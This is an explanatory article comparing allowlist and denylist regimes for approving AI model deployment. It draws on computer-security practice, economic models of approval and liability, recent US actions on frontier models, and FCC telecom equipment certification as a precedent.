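# Allowlists and Denylists for Deciding Which AI Models May Be Deployed

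## What allowlists and denylists of AI models are

An allowlist of AI models is a rule that lets companies deploy only the models a government has approved, while a denylist lets them deploy any model the government has not banned. Deploying a model means putting it into use or offering it to others, for instance as a chatbot, a component of another firm's software or a downloadable file. Governments have long applied both kinds of rule to other products, such as medicines and telecom equipment, and some now apply them to AI.

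The two regimes differ in their default rule for models that no one has yet assessed. An allowlist bars their deployment, while a denylist permits it. If a regulator had assessed every existing model without error, both lists would permit the same models, and it would not matter which one the law relied on. In practice, developers keep producing new models and altering old ones, so there are always some that no regulator has assessed, and the choice of regime is mostly a choice about how to treat them.

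The default rule also determines who must act and who bears the burden of proof. Under an allowlist, the developer must apply and persuade the government that the model is safe enough. Under a denylist, the government must find the model and prove, to the standard the law sets, that it is dangerous enough to ban. Either regime can make two kinds of error. A false approval lets a dangerous model into use, and the term includes a model that is allowed only because it isn't on the denylist, even though no official approved it. A false rejection keeps a safe and useful model out of use.

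### Origin in computer security

The terms come from computer security, where using an allowlist is called default deny and using a denylist is called default permit. An administrator can let a computer run only known good programs, or everything except known bad ones, as conventional antivirus software does. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, still used the older words whitelist and blacklist; the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has since changed to allow list and deny list, according to a training guide from CodePath. Security engineers have preferred default deny since the 1960s. It became one of a set of design principles in 1975, and Portland State University's course page *Access Control and Authorization* still teaches that access should be granted explicitly and otherwise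 refused. The reasoning was that a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to shut out someone who should have access, which people soon notice, while a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let someone in, which can go unnoticed for a long time. Even so, Sedgewick and colleagues found allowlisting more practical on centrally managed computers with a steady workload, and warned that it needs dedicated staff. A national market in AI models has neither a central administrator nor a steady workload, so the engineers' preference does not settle which approach governments should use.

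### AI models and access to them

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a developer obtains by training a program on data. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. These developers can refuse customers, watch for misuse and switch the model off. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, and these developers cannot recall the downloaded copies.

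*Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes one intermediate arrangement, called staged release. The developer widens access step by step while checking what harm has followed so far.

People also make new models, called derivative models, from existing ones. Fine-tuning trains a model's existing weights further, usually on much less data than the original training used, and can change the model's behavior or remove its safeguards. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, which requires no access to the other model's weights. Developers can also merge two models, or compress one so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Whoever writes a list of models has to decide whether an entry for the original also covers its derivatives.

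Much of the policy debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the US policy organisation Center for American Progress, points out that the term is therefore a moving benchmark. A frontier model soon falls behind the frontier, but it does not become less dangerous in itself. Developers and governments judge how dangerous a model is with safety evaluations, which test what it can do (such as find flaws in software or give useful advice on making a pathogen) or what it tends to do (such as deceive its users).

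### One model under each regime

Imagine a company that has just finished training a model called Heron. No one outside the company has seen it.

In a country with an allowlist, the company may not offer Heron to anyone until the regulator approves it. The company submits an application with the results of its safety evaluations, a description of the safeguards and whatever else the regulator requires. The regulator reviews the application, may run its own tests, and sends back questions. If Heron is in fact harmless, this delay hurts its would-be customers as well as the company. The regulator may then approve Heron outright, approve it with conditions, or refuse. If the evidence is inconclusive, Heron stays off the market, because doubt counts against the applicant. A backlog also keeps Heron off the market, unless the law treats an application as approved when the regulator misses a deadline.

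In a country with a denylist, the company releases Heron on the day it is ready. Nothing further happens unless someone notices a problem, whether a government tester, an outside researcher or a customer who was harmed. An agency then has to build a case, but the company holds much of the best evidence and need not hand it over unless another law requires it. The agency bears the burden of proof, so Heron stays in use if the case falls short. If the case succeeds, the agency adds Heron to the list and the company must withdraw it. The company can do this quickly if Heron runs on its own servers. If it published the weights, the agency can order websites to stop hosting them and businesses to stop using them, but people who already downloaded Heron still have it.

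A hospital that wants to use Heron checks that the model is on the allowlist in the first country and that it is not on the denylist in the second.

Computer administrators call the items in between a graylist, which Sedgewick and colleagues defined as the things that nobody has yet established to be either benign or malicious. They suggested that the computer might ask the user what to do with such an item or alert an administrator. A government could likewise treat unassessed models as a middle category, for example by letting a company offer Heron to a limited number of customers until the review is over.

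### What an entry covers and whom it binds

The listed unit, what a list names, can be broad or narrow. This matters when the company releases a revised Heron 1.1.

| Listed unit | What an entry covers | What happens to Heron 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every model the company makes, now or later | The entry covers it at once |
| Model | Heron in all its versions | The entry covers it, unless the changes amount to a new model |
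| Version | One exact set of weights | It needs an entry of its own |
| Category | Every model with some property, such as a given level of hacking ability | It depends on whether Heron 1.1 has the property |
| Use | A task, such as medical advice | The entry follows the task, whatever the version |

Software lists raise the same problem on a small scale. Sedgewick and colleagues considered a filename too weak to identify a program by itself, since an attacker can give a malicious file the name of a harmless one. They judged that the most accurate method is to combine the publisher's digital signature with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's exact contents. This can be a heavy burden to maintain, because the hash has to be replaced whenever the program changes. By contrast, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design once and then separately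 certifies a manufacturer to build duplicates of it, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains.

Broad entries can blur the distinction between allowlists and denylists. An allowlist that names developers permits all their future models without examination, so permission becomes the default for those companies. IEEE, the engineering association, says on a topic page about whitelisting that a whitelist that is too broad becomes a blacklist in practice. Similarly, a government that bans a whole category of models and then conditionally approves individual models within it has created an allowlist for that category.

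A category of models needs a boundary, and that boundary can leave out models it was meant to cover. NTIA noted that people were generating sexual abuse imagery with models well below ten billion parameters, the threshold then used for "dual-use foundation models", so a rule for models above that size would not have applied to the ones they used.

Lists also differ in scope. A rule may apply to all deployment in a country, or only to what the government buys, as with the ban on products of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in US civilian agencies that IANS's *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reported. It may also apply only to certain users. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic, a US developer, to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according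 to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off every customer, including Americans, so the order affected many more people than it Covered on its stated terms. Its exact terms are hard to check because the government had not published it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* observed. On June 30 Anthropic announced that the Department of Commerce had lifted the restriction, in a statement that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced.

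### Registration, notification and voluntary review

A requirement that companies report their models to the government is neither an allowlist nor a denylist if the government claims no power to block deployment. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed a national database in which developers would enter each frontier model before public deployment, with details such as the computing power used in training, the source of the training data and the results of any evaluations. The proposal ruled out licensing and mandatory standards, so a developer could register alarming test results and still deploy the model.

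The enforcement plan McKernon and colleagues proposed still comes close to an allowlist. Besides fines set as a percentage of annual turnover, they wanted businesses to verify that any frontier model they use is on the register, which would put unregistered models off limits to those businesses. The regulator would lack the power to refuse an entry on the merits, but a legislature could add that later. One law can also combine registration with authorisation. The EU's chemicals regulation, which they use as a comparison, requires companies to register any substance they make or import above one tonne a year, and to get special authorisation for substances of high concern.

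*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how regulation could move in stages toward an allowlist. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment, and in time regulators might have to approve particular runs in advance. Only the last step is an allowlist, and it would apply to training a model, well before deployment. A system's name doesn't reliably show which step a country has reached. China's filing system, for example, sounds like notification but works in practice as approval.

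The 2026 US arrangement is harder to classify. Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump on June 2 and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. By its own terms, the order's section on the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so on paper the government can examine a model but cannot block its release.

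The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in all but name, based on a sequence of events. The export controls on Anthropic's two models came ten days after the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI, another leading US developer, released its model GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said it did so at the government's request. In July, the news outlet Axios reported that the administration had approved the model's broad launch. In the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

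The article comes from a critic of the administration, and in the GPT-5.6 episode a company chose to follow a request that was not legally binding. But the government had just forced a competitor's models offline, and a company in that position may not feel free to decline. That earlier action used a denylist power, a restriction on named models after their release, and the threat of using it again could give a voluntary review much of the force of an allowlist. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much pressure companies face. In October, Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered.

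### Four tests for comparing the regimes

The first test is enforcement cost, meaning what the government and the companies must spend for the rule to work. An allowlist requires someone to examine every applicant, including the harmless majority, and to catch anyone who deploys a model without applying. A denylist requires someone to watch the whole market. When NTIA considered a policy of monitoring open-weight models and responding to the dangerous ones, it listed the expense to the government as a major drawback.

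The second is discouragement of innovation. This includes useful models that a rule blocks or delays, and models that developers never build because they expect a refusal or a ban. NTIA warned that restrictions on model weights could push investment and talent into more permissive countries. It also warned that monitoring burdens companies, especially small ones.

Third, evasion takes a different form under each regime. A developer or user can get around a denylist by renaming or altering a banned model until it no longer matches its entry. They can get around an allowlist by deploying a model without approval or by passing off an unapproved model as an approved one. Both regimes therefore depend on whether an inspector can tell which model is running.

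The last test is how well each kind of list fits with safety evaluation. An allowlist requires evidence that a model is safe enough, while a denylist requires evidence that it is dangerous. An evaluator can show that a model is able to write working attack software by getting it to do so. If the evaluator fails, the model may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have found how to elicit it.

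## Economic models of prior approval and later prohibition

Economists compare regimes such as prior approval and later prohibition by adding the losses from each regime's errors to its running costs. The total can account for enforcement costs, lost innovation and the accuracy of safety evaluations, though the simplest version leaves out evasion.

### A worked comparison

Suppose developers finish 1,000 models in a year and ten are dangerous. The values here are illustrative and are measured in units of the benefit of one safe model.

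| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of models | 1,000 |
| d | Share of models that are dangerous | 0.01 |
| b | Benefit of each safe model | 1 |
| H | Harm a dangerous model does if nobody stops it | left open |
| a | Share of dangerous models the government catches | 0.8 |
| f | Share of safe models that reviewers reject | 0.05 |
| c | Cost of reviewing one model | 0.02 |
| e | Cost of one attempt to ban a model | 0.5 |
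| t | Share of its harm a model does before a ban | 0.5 |

Under an allowlist, the government reviews every model. Society loses the cost of the reviews, the benefit of the safe models that reviewers reject, and the harm from the dangerous models that they approve:

Allowlist loss = N × [c + (1 − d) × f × b + d × (1 − a) × H]

The reviews cost 20, the false rejections cost 49.5 (5% of 990 safe models), and two dangerous models get through. The total is 2H + 69.5.

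Under a denylist, every model goes into use at once. The government tries to ban each dangerous model and succeeds with a share a of them, which by then have done part of their harm:

Denylist loss = N × d × [e + (a × t + 1 − a) × H]

Ten attempts cost 5. Eight models do half their harm before the ban and two escape it, so the total is 6H + 5. The allowlist therefore prevents an extra 4H of harm at an extra cost of 64.5, and it is the better regime when H exceeds about 16. In general, the two regimes break even at

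H = [c + (1 − d) × f × b − d × e] / (d × a × t)

Because d is in the denominator, the threshold depends heavily on how rare dangerous models are. With one dangerous model in 1,000 and the same rates, it rises to about 174. The government still pays for 1,000 reviews and reviewers still reject about 50 safe models, but the reviews prevent only a tenth as much harm. The share of rejected models that are safe rises from about 86% to about 98%.

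The threshold would rise from 16 to about 81 if the government could ban dangerous models after they had done only a tenth of their harm. If reviewers caught only four in ten dangerous models before release, and the denylist worked as before, both regimes would let through 6H of harm and the allowlist would be the worse choice at any value of H. The case for an allowlist therefore depends on how well pre-release tests work, which researchers have only partly measured.

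A government that knows roughly which models are likely to be dangerous can do better by combining an allowlist and a denylist than by using either alone. Suppose that 100 of the models are especially capable and that eight of the ten dangerous ones are among them. An allowlist is better for those 100 once H exceeds about 0.8, but for the other 900 only once H exceeds about 77. When H is between those values, the government should require approval for the capable group and use a denylist for the rest.

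The example favors the denylist by assuming that the government never bans a safe model by mistake and that the allowlist regulator cannot revoke an approval. But it favors the allowlist by assuming that a review takes no time and that reviewers catch as many dangerous models before release as the government does after watching them in use. It also treats every dangerous model as equally harmful. H could stand for an average, but a few catastrophes might dominate that average, and nobody can estimate it well. Finally, developers in the example build the same models and reveal the same information under either regime, while most of the formal literature is about how they would react to the rules.

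### Safety standards and liability

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) compares two ways of making people careful: requiring them to meet a safety standard before they act, and holding them liable for any harm they do. The working-paper version, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), gives the derivations.

Each party in the model spends an amount x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The ideal amount of care minimizes x + p(x)h, so parties who could do more harm should take more care. Each party knows its own h, but the regulator knows only how h varies across the population and must set one standard for everyone. The best single standard is the level of care that would be ideal for a party whose h is average. It makes parties with a lower h spend too much and lets those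 with a higher h spend too little.

Liability makes use of what the parties know, but it can be too weak an incentive to take care. A victim sues only with probability q, and a party cannot pay more than its assets, y. The party therefore chooses its spending on care, x, to minimize x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where p(x) is the probability of harm and h is the size of the harm. It takes too little care whenever q is below 1 or h exceeds y.

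Neither liability nor a safety standard is always better. In Shavell's numerical example, harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000. Liability does better than the best standard when parties have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, or have $70,000 and face a 65% chance. The standard does better at $60,000 and 50%. Using both is often best, and the standard can then be lower, because liability induces the more dangerous parties to exceed it. In the $80,000 case, adding liability lowers the best standard from $86.12 of care to $70.

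Several features of AI match the conditions that favor a rule set in advance. A model could do more harm than its developer could pay for, and victims may be unable to trace an injury to a particular model. Shavell also considered a regulator who knows something about the risk that the parties do not, and found that the case for regulation is stronger when the parties greatly underestimate the danger. The classified tests of hacking ability under the 2026 US order could give the government such knowledge.

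The model fits the choice between lists only loosely, though. An allowlist regulator examines models one by one, which costs money but gives it some of the knowledge that Shavell's regulator lacks. A denylist is also a weaker deterrent than liability, because a ban ends a developer's future sales but, unless another law provides for damages, lets the developer keep what it earned while the harm was happening. A denylist does share liability's advantage in administrative costs. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists these costs among four factors that decide between liability and regulation, and the working paper explains that courts act only after harm, while a regulator has to check compliance whether or not any harm occurs.

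### Approval, withdrawal and liability over time

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2021), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, added learning to the problem. A product is either good or bad for society, and at first nobody knows which. Before launch, the firm pays for tests. After launch, evidence continues to arrive at no direct cost, but a bad product does harm in the meantime. All the evidence is public, and everyone uses it to update their estimate of the probability that the product is good.

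The ideal policy sets three thresholds for the probability that the product is good. During testing, the firm should abandon the product if the probability falls to a low threshold and launch it if the probability reaches a high one. After launch, it should withdraw the product if the probability falls to a third threshold between those two. Left alone, the firm would launch immediately and never withdraw the product, because it earns the same from a bad product as from a good one.

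Henry and colleagues compared three remedies:

- Liability charges the firm for the time that a bad product spends on the market.
- Withdrawal regulation removes the product once the probability falls to a set level, much as a denylist would.
- Authorization sets a threshold for launch as well as one for withdrawal. It resembles an allowlist from which the regulator can strike entries.

The best choice depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. If none does, liability for the full harm alone produces the ideal outcome. If much of it does, liability discourages the firm from testing products that society would want, and authorization is better. The regulator should then drop liability and set both thresholds more leniently than the ideal, because strict thresholds would also discourage testing. Withdrawal regulation falls between the two in one respect.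 If it removes products at the same point as liability would, the firm tests more than under liability because it does not have to pay for the harm a bad product caused while on sale.

These results support allowlists less than they may seem to. In the model, authorization always includes the power to withdraw approval, and the regulator's reviews cost nothing, so adding prior approval to a denylist could hardly make things worse. The error-cost example suggests that review costs and false rejections determine whether prior approval helps.

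### When the developer knows more than the regulator

A developer usually knows things about its model that no regulator has seen. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) studies approval under that condition. In the paper's model, a firm knows whether its product is high or low type, while the regulator knows only the odds. The firm can run up to two experiments, whose results the regulator sees, and can apply for approval or give up along the way. Experiments and applications both cost money. The regulator has a higher standard than the firm. It would want to approve a high-type product after one successful experiment, but a low-type product only after two.

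When a firm applies after one success, the regulator cannot tell which type it is. Approving every such application would lead low-type firms to apply as well, while refusing them all would keep out good products. If the average applicant falls short of the standard, the regulator does best by refusing some applications at random, just often enough that a low-type firm gains nothing by applying early. It therefore makes both false approvals and false rejections, even though it reasons perfectly. It can deter the worst products but cannot screen out those just below the standard. The regulator would make neither error if it knew the product's type and could run the experiments itself.

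The model also makes a surprising prediction about firm size. False approvals should be more common among large firms, for which experiments are cheap, after short testing, and among smaller firms after long testing. Carpenter and Ting checked this against decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Among drugs that large firms had developed slowly, those from the more experienced firms were less likely to be withdrawn later in another highly developed country. The evidence for the prediction about short testing is thin. It was statistically significant only in a sample of 18 drugs, when revisions to a drug's label were taken as the sign of a mistaken approval.

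If AI developers behave similarly, the accuracy of review depends on who applies, whereas it was fixed in the error-cost example. A developer with alarming private results may decide not to apply, which improves the pool of applicants, while developers of borderline models apply in the hope of approval. A regulator can narrow the information gap by demanding all of a developer's test results or by running its own tests, but both raise the cost of review.

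Under a denylist, the developer's private knowledge causes a different problem, because the developer may prefer not to look for harm at all. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a regulator that can act only after a product is on the market. The firm divides limited resources between developing the product and investigating its harms. The regulator can fine or ban a product with proven harm, and may have some power to ban without proof. Figueroa and colleagues found that bans without proof are efficient only when the expected harm is very large.

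They also found that the rules that lead the regulator to act efficiently remove the firm's reason to investigate. When the expected harm is moderate, the regulator leaves a product of unknown harm on sale, so anything the firm discovers can only bring a fine. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such a product. The firm could escape the ban by proving how harmful its product is, but the efficient fine would then take all of its profit. To get firms to investigate, the government has to accept some inefficient decisions later, for instance by capping fines. Figueroa and colleagues also assume that neither profit nor harm accumulates while the regulator investigates, so their model leaves out the delay before a ban, which accounts for most of the denylist's losses in the error-cost example.

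*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models developers who sincerely expect less harm from AI than the rest of society does, and a regulator who cannot observe each developer's beliefs. A tax on actual harm works badly because an optimistic developer expects to pay little. A tax on expected harm would have to be adjusted to each developer's beliefs, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their tax.

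Under the best policy in the economic model, the regulator allows full release at once if uncertainty about an AI model's harm is low. If uncertainty is high, the regulator first permits a test on a limited number of users, then approves wider release or orders withdrawal. This amounts to an allowlist for the uncertain cases only, much like the split between the 100 capable models and the other 900.

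Two assumptions help produce this result. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, so the regulator cannot be too cautious by that measure. They also assume that harm to others grows in proportion to the number of users, which makes a small test fairly safe. That assumption would not hold for a model that a single user could use to cause mass harm.

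### When a release cannot be undone

A denylist is attractive partly because a government can learn from real use and correct its mistakes. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, studied when that advantage justifies allowing an activity first. In their model, a regulator decides whether to allow an activity whose effect on welfare is uncertain. Everyone learns the true effect in the next period only if the regulator allows the activity, and the regulator can then order the firm to undo it at a cost k. The regulator should block the activity in advance only if its expected effect is negative and k is above some threshold.

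Whether a regulator should allow a risky release can depend on whether the release can be undone. Suppose that releasing a model is worth 1 per period with probability 0.9 and −20 per period with probability 0.1, so the expected value is −1.1 per period. Suppose also that the regulator learns which case holds after the first period, and that the second period counts five times as much as the first. If the regulator allows the release and undoes it in the bad case at a cost of k, the expected value is −1.1 + 5 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.1k, or 3.4 − 0.1k. Allowing the release is then better than refusing it if k is less than 34, even though the expected value per period is negative. If nobody can undo the release, the expected value is 6 × −1.1, or −6.6, and the regulator should refuse.

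Undoing a release causes modest losses when a model runs on its developer's servers, mainly to customers who have built products on it. The release of an open-weight model effectively cannot be undone, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Ottaviani and Wickelgren showed that a wider spread of possible outcomes strengthens the case for allowing an activity that the regulator can reverse, since there is more to learn. When nobody can reverse the release, a wider spread around the same average makes no difference, because the regulator learns the outcome too late to act on it.

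The same change can be made in the error-cost example. If a ban on an open-weight model prevented none of the remaining harm, all ten dangerous models would do their full damage and the denylist loss would be 10H + 5. The allowlist would then be better when H exceeds about 8, half the original threshold. The threshold falls much further, from about 81 to about 8, in the case where a ban comes after a tenth of the harm. In reality a ban would prevent some of the remaining harm, for example by getting large websites to remove the files, so the true threshold lies between about 8 and the original figure.

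In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, the regulator should allow any release with a positive expected value, even an irreversible one, so irreversibility does not justify refusing every open-weight release. Guerreiro and colleagues reached the same rule for an irreversible release, but only by giving the second period no weight, which also makes testing worthless. Developers of open-weight models can do better by releasing in stages, starting with a trial on their own servers. Unlike publication, the trial is reversible, so a government could require approval for publishing the weights while regulating hosted access with a denylist.

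A firm can also make its own activity harder to undo. Ottaviani and Wickelgren cite Facebook's integration of its platform with WhatsApp, which made a later breakup harder, and conclude that firms' ability to do this weakens the case for relying on later control. An AI developer that expected a ban could publish its model's weights, though it would give up some revenue from selling access. Later control may also deter a firm from starting a project that would be profitable and beneficial on average, because the firm fears an order to undo its work. Ottaviani and Wickelgren found cases where the government does better by promising not to revisit an approval.

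Learning from use also works badly when harm is rare and extreme. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out that if a technology's harms come as occasional disasters, people grow more confident that it is safe the longer they go without one. A denylist based on evidence of harm would not block such a technology until after the first disaster. The paper's solution is a fixed tax with a hard limit on how much the technology is used, which the regulator can adjust as it learns. A developer could apply such a limit to a hosted model, but nobody can count or cap the users of downloaded weights.

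### Delays to protective uses

Opponents of prior approval reply that it also holds back models that prevent harm, such as those that find security flaws or help to develop medicines. There is a precedent in drug regulation. Carpenter and Ting mention an estimate by the physician William Wardell that the late arrival of one beta-blocker, a heart drug, caused over 10,000 deaths a year in the United States. They add that the estimate had no rigorous statistical method behind it and that they know of no replication. They also cite an FDA epidemiologist's estimate that the painkiller Vioxx, which the agency had approved, caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths.

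Theory offers some support for this reply. Protective uses mostly benefit people other than the developer, and Henry and colleagues found that large benefits of this kind call for earlier approval. They argued that regulators should therefore approve COVID-19 vaccines sooner and rely more on evidence from use. But their model assumes that a regulator can withdraw a product completely and at no cost. A health agency can stop giving a vaccine as soon as bad results appear. The argument therefore applies much better to hosted models, which can also be withdrawn, than to open-weight models, which can't be fully withdrawn once people have downloaded them.

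The error-cost example shows roughly how large the protective benefits would have to be. Suppose that waiting for review reduces the value of each approved safe model by a tenth, as a one-month review would for a model that stays useful for ten months. This delay alone raises the threshold for H from about 16 to about 40. Suppose also that the safe models provide protection worth G in total. The allowlist loses 14.5% of G through false rejections and delay. For that loss to outweigh the 4H of harm that the allowlist prevents, G would have to be about 28H, nearly three times all the harm that the ten dangerous models could do.

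But if the review took half of each model's useful life, the allowlist would lose 52.5% of G, and protection worth about 8H would be enough. For open-weight models, where the allowlist prevents 8H of harm, the protection would have to be worth about 15H. The reply is therefore strong only if the review is slow, and it is stronger still if protective models also guard against dangers unrelated to AI.

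A government can avoid some of the delay by letting some users have a model before the review ends. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of limited release to learn about risks. Limited release could also give people who repair software access to a model before people who attack software get it. But someone would have to choose the early users, and might leave out a small hospital or local utility that needed the protection.

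## How telecom equipment gets approved

In the economic models, the case for an allowlist depends on what reviews cost and how many bad products they stop. The United States has required approval for telecom equipment for decades, and its record provides actual cost figures and some evidence about mistakes in the reviews.

### From AT&T's control to public registration

For much of the twentieth century, AT&T ran most of the US telephone system. Its tariffs, the terms of service it filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), barred customers from attaching equipment that the telephone company had not supplied. This amounted to an allowlist kept by a private company whose subsidiary made the permitted equipment. AT&T argued that other firms' devices could damage the network or injure its repair workers. It even applied the rule to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece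 so people nearby could not overhear a call, until a federal appeals court ruled against the ban in 1956.

The Carterfone, sold by Thomas Carter, was a cradle that held an ordinary telephone handset so that someone on a two-way radio could talk to someone on the telephone. It had no electrical connection to the line. In 1968 the FCC ruled that AT&T's tariff was unreasonable because it barred harmless devices along with harmful ones. The ruling still let telephone companies propose rules against harmful equipment. AT&T then let customers connect their own equipment electrically, but only through a protective device they had to rent from the telephone company.

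In 1975 the FCC adopted a registration program to replace that arrangement. The program took full effect in 1977, after court challenges failed. Once a manufacturer had submitted test data showing that its product would not harm the network, customers could plug it into a standard jack.

The reform therefore replaced one allowlist with another. The new gatekeeper did not sell competing products, and it used published standards to judge only whether a device would harm the network. An AI allowlist could create the same conflict of interest that AT&T had if leading developers wrote its criteria or ran its tests, because they would be judging their competitors.

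The history of modems and answering machines is good evidence that registration let outside firms compete, but it does not show how much of the later growth registration caused. People often credit Carterfone and registration with the spread of these devices, and there is a plausible mechanism. Before registration, many computer users pressed a telephone handset into an acoustic coupler, which sent data down the line as sound. Afterwards, independent firms could sell modems that plugged straight into the wall, such as the Hayes Smartmodem of 1981. But AT&T already offered its own modems in the early 1960s, answering machines are older still, and microprocessors became much cheaper in the same years as registration took hold.

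### Two routes to market

Registration dealt with devices attached to telephone lines. A separate FCC program, equipment authorization, deals with devices that emit radio energy, which now include most electronics. It exists mainly to prevent interference with radio communications, but it also enforces limits on people's exposure to radio waves. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026), an order that revised the program, describes two routes to authorization.

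The lighter procedure is the supplier's declaration of conformity. The company checks for itself that its product meets the limits, keeps the records and starts selling, without filing an application or using an accredited laboratory. Companies mostly use it for products that emit radio energy only as a by-product, such as computer monitors.

Most devices that transmit on purpose, such as phones and Wi-Fi routers, need certification:

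1. The company registers once with the FCC for a code that identifies it.
2. A laboratory that the FCC recognizes measures the device's emissions and writes a report.
3. The company sends the report and an application to a private certification body, with a signed statement that everything in it is true.
4. The certification body approves the device if it can meet the technical standards and approval would serve the public interest, the test set out in the FCC's *Grant of application* (2018).
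5. The certification body passes the file to the FCC, which publishes the parts that are not confidential.
6. The company labels each unit with an FCC ID, made up of its own code and one for the product, which anyone can look up.

The ID shows an inspector which approval is claimed for a device, but it doesn't prove that the device matches the one tested in the laboratory. The ID may also be missing. The FCC's *TCB Surveillance* (2023), a presentation to certification bodies, described improper labels as a growing problem.

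*Recent Activities of the TCB Council* (Czumak, 2023) reports that private certification bodies began work in 2000 and now issue all FCC certifications. When the FCC created the system in 1998, it planned to move its staff from processing applications to enforcement. There are now 39 certification bodies, 23 in the United States and the rest in seven countries that have mutual recognition agreements with it.

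An AI regulator could use the same two routes, with certification for especially capable models and self-declaration for the rest. Self-declaration is closer to a denylist than an allowlist, because the product goes on sale unless someone finds a fault, though the supplier has to test it first and is answerable for a false declaration.

### Volume, time and cost

Companies filed about 2,332 applications a month in 2020 and 3,309 in 2022, according to the FCC's *Equipment Authorization System Updates* (2023). The FCC's *TCB Market Surveillance* (2024) counted 33,925 authorizations in 2023. The FCC estimates that a certification body spends an average of 8.1 hours on an application, while testing a complex device can take more than 100 hours. At 8.1 hours each, the 2023 authorizations would have taken about 275,000 hours, the work of roughly 130 full-time reviewers. Laboratories and certification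 bodies charge for their services, so manufacturers bear most of this cost directly.

These figures show that a country can run an allowlist for tens of thousands of products a year if each review takes about a day. An allowlist for frontier models would receive far fewer applications, but each would probably need much more work.

When the methods for testing a new technology are still immature, the private certification body must ask the FCC for guidance. FCC staff then examine the results, ask questions and may demand a sample before the body can approve the device. The FCC gave inconsistent figures for this review. In its cost estimate, it put the usual length at two to six weeks, but elsewhere in the same order it wrote that the queue can take several months. It also gave two totals for 2025, 1,202 items and about 3,369 applications, and may have been counting different things. These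 would be about 4% and 10% of all authorizations in 2023.

Nearly every frontier model would belong in this category today, because evaluators are still working out how to test them. A regulator following the FCC's terms could not hand the work to private reviewers until the test methods were settled, though it could hand over one kind of test at a time. The delay would also matter more for a frontier model, which soon falls behind newer ones, than for a router that stays on sale for years.

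Once devices are on sale, certification bodies must test a sample of those they approved, generally 5%, or 1% for some equipment. At 5%, the approvals from 2023 would have required about 1,700 tests. One of the 39 bodies did not meet its obligations on time that year. In its 2026 order, the FCC told staff to write a procedure for when a manufacturer will not supply samples, and to publicize significant violations.

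Companies that lie in an application also risk penalties. In 2024 the FCC proposed the maximum fine against Eken, a Chinese maker of doorbell cameras, for false statements. Fines are harder to collect from foreign companies, and the FCC has complained that some used an international convention on serving legal papers to avoid answering for repeated violations. A government that approved foreign AI models would have the same problem unless it required each applicant to have a representative in the country.

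### Updating an approved device

Manufacturers often change a product after approval, for example by replacing a part that has become scarce. FCC rules let them make "permissive changes" under the original approval and require a new certification only for more fundamental ones. The last column below gives a rough counterpart for AI models.

| Change to the device | What the manufacturer must do | Possible AI counterpart |
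|---|---|---|
| Class I: no reported characteristic gets worse | File nothing | A fix that leaves every evaluation result at least as good |
| Class II: a reported characteristic gets worse but stays within the limits | Submit new test results and wait for acceptance | Fine-tuning that raises a risk score but keeps it below the threshold |
| Class III: new software takes a software-defined radio beyond its approved frequencies, type of signal or power | Submit new test results and wait for acceptance | An update that lets the model operate other software |
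| A change to the basic frequency or signal circuits, or to the maximum power of a conventional radio | Apply for a new certification | A newly trained model |

For Heron 1.1, the revised model imagined earlier, such a system would neither require a full new review for every small revision nor permit everything that carries the Heron name. Telecom manufacturers compare a changed device with the characteristics they reported for the original approval, rather than with the previous version, so they cannot pass off a large change as a series of small ones.

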